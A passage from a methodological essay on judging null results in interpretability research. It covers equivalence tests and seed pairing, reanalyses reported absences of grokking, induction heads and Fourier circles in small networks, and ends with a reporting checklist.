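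Using a shape of 1.4 to plan repeated runs of one configuration would be a serious mistake. It implies that the earliest of ten runs groks 81% sooner than a single run, so ten runs at a fifth of the usual length would seem to be enough to see grokking. With the shape of 15 that matches the repeated seeds, almost certainly none of those short runs would grok. The model also can't test whether a mechanism is absent, because it assumes that every run would eventually grok.

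### When a difference is not significant

Many claims of absence rest on a comparison. A researcher may report that trained networks score no higher than untrained ones on a test for induction heads, or that removing some data did not change how often a mechanism formed. The usual evidence is a difference that is not statistically significant, which means only that the data would not be surprising if the true difference were zero. With few runs, the same data may also be unsurprising if the true difference is large.

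*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled only 100, so the trial had just a 5% chance of detecting the difference they considered worthwhile. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the confidence interval included differences of up to 20 percentage points.

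An equivalence test starts from the assumption that a difference large enough to matter exists, then checks whether the data rule it out. The researcher first chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains a version that uses two one-sided tests, one for a difference at the upper margin and one for a difference at the lower margin. The data must rule out both. At the usual 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margins. If only an increase would matter, the upper test is enough.

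For example, suppose a researcher measures the highest prefix-matching score in each of ten models before and after training. The score rises by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.03 between models. In the positive controls, heads improve predictions only once the score has risen by more than 0.05, so the researcher has chosen 0.05 as the margin.

The standard error is 0.03/√10 = 0.0095. An ordinary test divides the average rise by this figure and gives *t* = 1.05 (*p* = 0.32), which is not significant. The equivalence test measures the distance to the margin:

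*t* = (0.01 − 0.05) / 0.0095 = −4.2

The t-statistic is below −1.83, the threshold for ten models at the 5% level, so the data rule out an average rise of 0.05. The upper confidence limit for the average rise is 0.027.

With only three models and the same average and standard deviation, the difference would again not be significant in the ordinary test. But the standard error would be 0.017 and the upper limit 0.061, which is above the margin. After either experiment, a report could correctly say that "training did not significantly raise the score", but only the experiment with ten models is evidence that the average rise is too small to matter.

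The researcher has to fix the margin before seeing the results, because afterwards they could always pick one just above the upper limit. If there is no positive control or theory to base a margin on, Lakens proposes using the smallest effect that the available sample could reliably detect. That makes the test feasible, but a small study will then have a wide margin and can support only a weak claim.

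Nine models with no change and one with a rise of 0.10 would give almost exactly the same average and standard deviation as in the example. The average rise would be negligible, but one model might have formed a weak induction head, and the test would not reveal it. If a mechanism forms with some seeds but not others, the researcher also has to check each run against the threshold and apply the limit for a row of failures.

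### Pairing runs by seed

Running each seed under both conditions, as Ootani did, makes a comparison more precise by removing the differences between seeds.

Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the success rates in the two conditions, *D* the difference between them, and *d* the share of seeds whose outcome changes. With *n* seeds per condition, the variance of the estimated difference is

- unpaired: [*r*₁(1 − *r*₁) + *r*₂(1 − *r*₂)] / *n*
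- paired: (*d* − *D*²) / *n*

In Ootani's comparison of one processor thread with four, pairing reduces the standard error from 3.6 percentage points to 2.3. Reaching the same precision without pairing would take about 700 seeds per condition. Pairing helped less in the comparison of CPU and GPU, where outcomes depended less on the seed. There it improved precision only as much as running about 30% more seeds would have.

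The thread data can also illustrate an equivalence test for success rates. The observed difference was 2.3 points in favour of four threads, with a 90% interval from 1.5 points in favour of one thread to 6.2 in favour of four. That interval would establish equivalence within a margin of 10 points but not 5. Ootani did not set a margin in advance, so this is not a formal result.

Lakens gives a formula for the sample size that an equivalence test needs. Applied approximately to success rates, for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence when the true difference is zero, it becomes

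*n* = 8.56 × *v* / *m*²

where *m* is the margin and *v* is the numerator of the variance above. With the thread experiment's figures and a margin of 10 points, the researcher needs 140 seeds per condition with pairing and 328 without. Halving the margin quadruples both numbers. With ten paired seeds, the smallest margin that gives the same chance is about 37 points, so ten seeds can hardly ever show that two conditions have similar success rates. Ootani likewise treats differences of less than about 30 points between groups of ten as noise.

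Pass-or-fail results discard information that a small experiment needs. Ootani compared a single network with a pipeline of two networks, one for multiplication and one for addition, at learning *ab* + *cd* modulo 10 from 160 examples. At a weight decay of 0.01, the single network passed the 70% accuracy threshold with none of ten seeds, and the pipeline passed it with four. A test that counts only the four seeds with different outcomes gives a *p*-value of 0.125, which is not significant. But the pipeline was more accurate with all ten seeds, averaging 70% compared with 20%. A test that counts which method was more accurate with each seed gives a *p*-value of 0.002.

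The exact test for paired outcomes can't reach the 5% level unless the outcome changes for at least six seeds, even if every change is in the same direction. Someone who expects few changes should therefore compare a continuous score, such as held-out accuracy or loss, or plan for many more seeds.

Pairing works only to the extent that a seed fixes the same things in both conditions. If the conditions differ in network width, the same seed produces different initial weights, and only the data split and batch order can match. The researcher can still pair the runs, but the gain will probably be smaller.

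## Judging four reported absences

The same questions apply to every reported absence. How long did training last compared with the forecast onset, and how many independent runs failed? Did the mechanism form in a closely matched control, and did any progress measure move in the failed runs? Could the detector have found the mechanism if it had been there? The reports of the four cases below omit most of the forecasts needed to answer these questions, but their figures are detailed enough to calculate those forecasts.

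### No grokking at a weight decay of 0.01

In the March weight-decay sweep, none of ten transformers grokked within 15,000 steps at a weight decay of 0.01. Truong and colleagues classify this setting as a regime without grokking. They explain that the squared norm was about 15,000 both at memorization and afterwards, so there was no difference for weight decay to reduce.

Their figures show that a gap was opening. The squared norm fell 19%, from 14,686 at memorization to 11,877. These runs never grokked, so 11,877 is only the squared norm when training stopped, not that of a network that generalizes.

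The drop is what weight decay should have produced in that time. In runs at a weight decay of 1, Truong and colleagues found that the squared norm shrank at a rate of 1.41ηλ per step. With a learning rate (η) of 0.001 and a weight decay (λ) of 0.01, the rate is 0.0000141, and 15,000 steps give

14,686 × e^(−0.0000141 × 15,000) ≈ 11,890

All ten runs at a weight decay of 0.1 grokked, and their squared norm afterwards was 1,942. If the runs at 0.01 had to reach the same level, the delay after memorization would be

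ln(14,686 / 1,942) / 0.0000141 ≈ 143,000 steps

The May preprint by Truong and colleagues implies a slower rate of 0.24 × 2ηλ, or 0.0000048 per step, for a forecast of about 421,000 steps. Neither preprint contains either forecast. The faster rate describes the start of the runs better, because the slower one predicts a squared norm of about 13,700 at step 15,000. But the slower rate is an average over whole delays, and shrinkage slows as a delay goes on.

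It slows down because AdamW's steps counteract the decay, so the norm levels off at a floor. In theory, the floor for the squared norm is proportional to η/λ, so it is higher when weight decay is weaker. At a weight decay of 0.01, the floor could be above 1,942, and the norm would never fall that far. The network might still grok, since the norm after grokking also rises as weight decay falls, from 266 at a weight decay of 1 to 1,942 at 0.1.

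The forecasts are therefore rough, but other methods also give figures far above 15,000.

| Basis of the forecast for a weight decay of 0.01 | Steps | Share covered by 15,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Power law fitted to the faster runs in the March sweep | 51,000 | 29% |
| Constant memorization time plus a delay proportional to 1/λ | 121,000 | 12% |
| Time for the squared norm to reach 1,942, March rate | 143,000 | 10% |
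| Time for the squared norm to reach 1,942, May rate | 421,000 | 4% |
| May runs at a weight decay of 0.097, scaled by 1/λ | 441,000 | 3% |

The May runs are slower partly because they trained on 40% of the table instead of 50%, so the first three rows are the fairer comparison for the March result.

A comparison with the control leads to the same conclusion. If the effect of weight decay depends on λ multiplied by the number of steps, 15,000 steps at λ = 0.01 have the same effect as 1,500 steps at λ = 0.1. The runs at λ = 0.1 needed 12,700 steps on average. If Truong and colleagues had stopped those runs at step 1,500, they would have recorded ten failures at λ = 0.1 too.

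They did allow more time at lower learning rates, up to 200,000 steps at the lowest, where four of five runs grokked. With a limit of 15,000 steps, that setting would have looked like another regime without grokking.

The number of runs and the control are good. Ten failures limit the share of runs that grok within 15,000 steps to 26%, and the control differs only in its weight decay of 0.1. But more seeds would not have helped, because no forecast predicts grokking within 15,000 steps.

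Measuring the circuit would have been more useful. In five runs at a weight decay of 1, Truong and colleagues calculated how much of the output's energy lay outside the frequencies that finished networks use. The share was 10 to 16% before grokking and less than 0.4% afterwards. The same measurement at weight decays of 0.1 and 0.01, taken at matching values of λ × steps, could have shown whether the slow runs were following the same course as the control.

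Truong and colleagues give a better explanation later in the March preprint, where they attribute the failure to the norm shrinking too slowly for practical training budgets. They repeat this explanation in May, when they report that networks with a weight decay of 0.01 had not grokked within 50,000 steps either. Those runs were longer, but 50,000 steps is only 11% of the forecast scaled from the same setup. At a weight decay of 0.001, the squared norm rose slightly, from 14,808 to 15,060, so the shrinkage formula cannot give a forecast there.

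The null result at 0.01 is therefore almost no evidence about whether these networks can grok. A useful repeat would first train at a weight decay of 0.03, where the power law predicts about 24,000 steps and the form with a constant predicts about 41,000. The result would show which forecast to trust at 0.01. If it supported the forecast of 143,000 steps, the training budget at 0.01 would be 3.4 times that, or about 490,000 steps.

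### A task that ten seeds failed to learn

None of ten seeds learned *ab* + *cd* modulo 10 from about 8% of the 10,000 possible inputs, but the same network learned it from 40%. Ootani concludes that the network had too little data, not too little capacity. The success at 40% shows that the network has enough capacity, because the architecture, starting weights and task were the same.

It is less clear whether 8% of the inputs is too little data or only slows learning. Ootani limited training by epochs, so the runs with less data also had fewer steps. The table assumes batches of 16 and 1,200 epochs, the lower of Ootani's usual limits.

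| Share of inputs | Training examples | Steps in 1,200 epochs | Runs that learned the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 8% | about 800 | 60,000 | 0 of 10 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 75,000 | 0 of 5 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 150,000 | 4 of 10 |
| 30% | 3,000 | 225,000 | 10 of 10 |
| 40% | 4,000 | 300,000 | 5 of 5 |

Less data normally requires more steps. Kataria found that the number of steps needed scales as the data fraction to the power −2.04. At that rate, a run on 8% of the inputs would need about 27 times as many steps as one on 40%. A limit of 60,000 steps would be enough only if the runs at 40% succeeded within about 2,200 steps, or nine epochs. Ootani's networks took 1,600 to 3,800 steps to learn simple addition at a favourable weight decay, so they seem unlikely to have learned the harder task that fast.

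This forecast is very rough because Kataria's exponent comes from other networks and larger data fractions, and it cannot hold near the minimum amount of data. The null result could mean that the network needs more time or that it can never infer the rule from 800 examples.

A related task provides some evidence that the limit was not too short for small training sets in general. With a modulus of 7, the model learned *ab* + *cd* from 10% of the inputs with all three seeds, within about 75,000 steps. But that task is easier than its 10,000 inputs suggest, because the digits 7, 8 and 9 are equivalent to 0, 1 and 2 modulo 7. This leaves only 7⁴ = 2,401 distinct cases, and a thousand examples cover a much larger share of these than of the 10,000 cases for a modulus of 10.

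Ootani varied only the amount of data in this comparison and kept weight decay at its default of 0.01. More data was therefore enough for the success at 40% without stronger weight decay, at least when it came with more steps. In Ootani's addition runs, moderately strong weight decay did make success more common.

Stronger weight decay might still help at 8%, and testing it would help separate the two explanations. It should speed up a network that is only slow, but not help one whose training set is below the critical size that Varma and colleagues proposed. The other test is to give the 8% runs at least 300,000 steps, as many as the 40% runs had.

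The detector is adequate here. Ootani tested every run on the same 1,000 held-out inputs, where a guessing network scores 10%, give or take about 1 point. Using the best accuracy in each run would also have revealed an ability that appeared and then faded. Before extending the runs, it would be worth checking that the networks had fitted their 800 training examples.

Ten failures put the upper limit on the success rate at 26%. The limit applies to this pretrained network when it is trained on about 800 examples for as many epochs as Ootani used. We can infer nothing from it about larger training sets, and little about much longer training.

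### No induction heads in short contexts

Aoyama and colleagues found no induction heads in two-layer models with contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens. They trained each model on 1 billion tokens of web text in batches of 16. The forecasts below come from their law for batch and context size.

| Context size | Forecast onset (tokens) | Training length divided by forecast | Score needed to rule out chance | Runs |
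|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.6 million | 180 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 8 | 7.3 million | 140 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 16 | 9.4 million | 110 | 0.16 | 1 |

These forecasts are extrapolations. Aoyama and colleagues state that the law holds between 500 and 2 million tokens per step, and a batch of 16 sequences of 16 tokens has 256. At a context of 64, the law's forecast was already about a quarter too early.

The measured onsets provide a check that does not depend on the law. When the context shrank from 256 to 64 tokens, the number of steps to onset tripled, from 6,700 to 20,300. If it tripled again between 64 and 16, the onset would come after about 61,000 steps, or 16 million tokens. Training lasted more than 60 times as long. The number of steps would have had to grow about 190-fold, instead of threefold, for the onset to come after 1 billion tokens.

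A plausible reason the heads did not form is that short contexts contain few repeated pairs of tokens. Aoyama and colleagues saw the same failure when they reduced repetition at a fixed context size.

However, the law predicts only when the score begins to rise, and the rise was less steep with shorter contexts. With a 16-token context, a head could have begun to form on time but grown so slowly that its score was still indistinguishable from chance after 1 billion tokens of training. This is unlikely, because Aoyama and colleagues describe the curve as flat, but an upper confidence limit on its slope would show how much growth the data allow.

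The detector is much more sensitive at a context of 16 tokens than at 4. At 4, a head could give half of its attention to the right token and still score below the threshold of 0.72. The test sequence at this length is also just two tokens repeated, A B A B, so the token that an induction head should attend to is always the previous one. A head that always attended to the previous token would get a perfect score, so a high score would not have been evidence of an induction head. A low score is easier to interpret, since it means the model had no strong head of either kind.

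The main weakness is the small number of runs. Aoyama and colleagues trained one model at each short context, and their repeat runs with other seeds covered only contexts of 64 tokens or more. A single failure is compatible with a formation rate of up to 95%. Even treating the three short contexts as three runs of one configuration, which ignores important differences between them, would lower that limit only to 63%.

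Seeds agreed closely at the longer contexts, but this is only weak evidence that they would agree at 16 tokens. Induction heads did form at the next longer context Aoyama and colleagues tested, so 16 tokens is near the boundary between success and failure. In the grokking experiments, the seed affected the outcome most near such boundaries.

Training ten models on 100 million tokens each would have used the same computing time as the single long run and given a stronger result. Each model would still have trained for about six times the later forecast of 16 million tokens, and ten failures would have lowered the limit on the formation rate to 26%. The existing run shows convincingly that the head was not just a little late with that seed, but it cannot show that other seeds would also fail.

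### A missing circle in a small language model

Ootani started with Glimmer-1-Base, a published language model with 11,856 weights. Its developers had pretrained it on 500,000 tokens of educational web text, and it still scored at chance on standard language benchmarks. Ootani then trained it on sums written as text, such as "7+5=".

Ootani reports finding no clean circle among the digit embeddings of Glimmer-1-Base, even in networks that had generalized. An embedding is the list of numbers with which a network first represents a token, and each list in this model has 16 numbers. Circles are the textbook pattern for modular addition, and the adding network of Nanda and colleagues represented its inputs as points on them.

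These networks can already do the task, so they must be using some mechanism. The claim is that they do not use a particular one. Their embeddings might still become more orderly with further training, but none of the delay laws describes how embeddings change after a network has generalized, so we have no forecast to compare with the training budget.

More seriously, a circle is harder to recognize among ten digits than among 113 numbers. Apart from its average position, any arrangement of ten points is an exact sum of waves with five frequencies. It can vary in nine independent ways, two for each of the frequencies 1 to 4 and one for frequency 5. In a random arrangement, each of the first four frequencies accounts for an average of 2/9, or 22%, of the variation. With 113 numbers there are 56 frequencies, and each accounts for only 1.8%.

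If a single frequency accounts for half the variation, that share is 28 times the random level with 113 numbers, but only 2.25 times with ten digits. A test on digits needs a threshold that takes this into account. The pretrained model's embeddings before any training on arithmetic are a natural baseline.

It also matters which networks count as having generalized. Ootani's addition task treats 7 + 5 and 5 + 7 as different inputs. If a network trains on a random 80 of the 100 pairs, the reversed version of a held-out pair is among the training examples about 73% of the time:

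0.9 × 80/99 ≈ 0.73

The factor of 0.9 excludes pairs such as 4 + 4, which are the same in reverse. A network that memorized its training pairs and learned only that the order of the two numbers does not matter would therefore score about 73%, which is above Ootani's threshold of 70%. It would have no circuit for addition, so there would be no reason to expect a circle. The absence of a circle means more in networks with held-out accuracy close to 100%.

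The claim also covers only the embeddings. A network could arrange the digits periodically in a later layer, so the missing circle in the embeddings does not rule out a Fourier circuit. Ootani found that the outputs of the successful networks were more periodic than those of the unsuccessful ones, but acknowledges that this is partly true by definition, since the correct answers to modular addition are periodic. The periodic outputs are therefore not independent evidence for a Fourier circuit.

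Ootani's positive control, the weight-decay sweep, checks the measurement of success rates but not the test for a circle. The preprint also does not identify the complete circuit that the network uses, so it does not show what the network might use in place of a circle. Ootani does cite Zhong and colleagues (2023), who found that trained networks divide between two algorithms for modular addition.

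A control for the test would require no training. A researcher could write an artificial circle into the ten digit embeddings, add increasing amounts of noise and record the noise level at which the test stops detecting the circle. A second control would fix the digit embeddings in a perfect circle and train the rest of the network, much as Singh and colleagues did when they supplied parts of an induction circuit. If that network learned the task, the result would show that a model this small can use a circle but does not need to form one.

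The evidence supports the claim that this small model can learn modular arithmetic without a clean circle in its digit embeddings, but not the broader claim that the model has no Fourier circuit.

### A checklist for reporting a null result

A report of a missing mechanism should include:

- **Setup:** the architecture, task, data, optimizer, learning rate, type and strength of weight decay, batch size, context size and starting weights.
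- **Training length:** the steps and tokens in each run, the forecast onset, and the runs or law behind the forecast.
- **Runs:** the number of independent runs and the upper limit on the formation rate, with separate counts for runs that diverged or never fitted their training data.
- **Positive control:** when the mechanism formed in the control, and every way in which the control differs from the failed runs.
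- **Detector:** the threshold, the score of an untrained network, and the share of known cases that the detector finds.
- **Scores over time:** the highest and final score in each run, and the spacing of the measurements.
- **Progress measures:** their values in the failed runs and in the control at a comparable stage.
- **Claim:** the configuration and training length to which the absence applies.

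One two-layer model with a 16-token context, trained on web text in batches of 16, had no head with a prefix-matching score distinguishable from chance (0.16) in 1 billion tokens of training. That is 60 to 110 times the forecast onset. With a 64-token context, the same model began to form an induction head after about 21 million tokens. Because there was only one run at 16 tokens, as many as 95% of such runs could still form an induction head.
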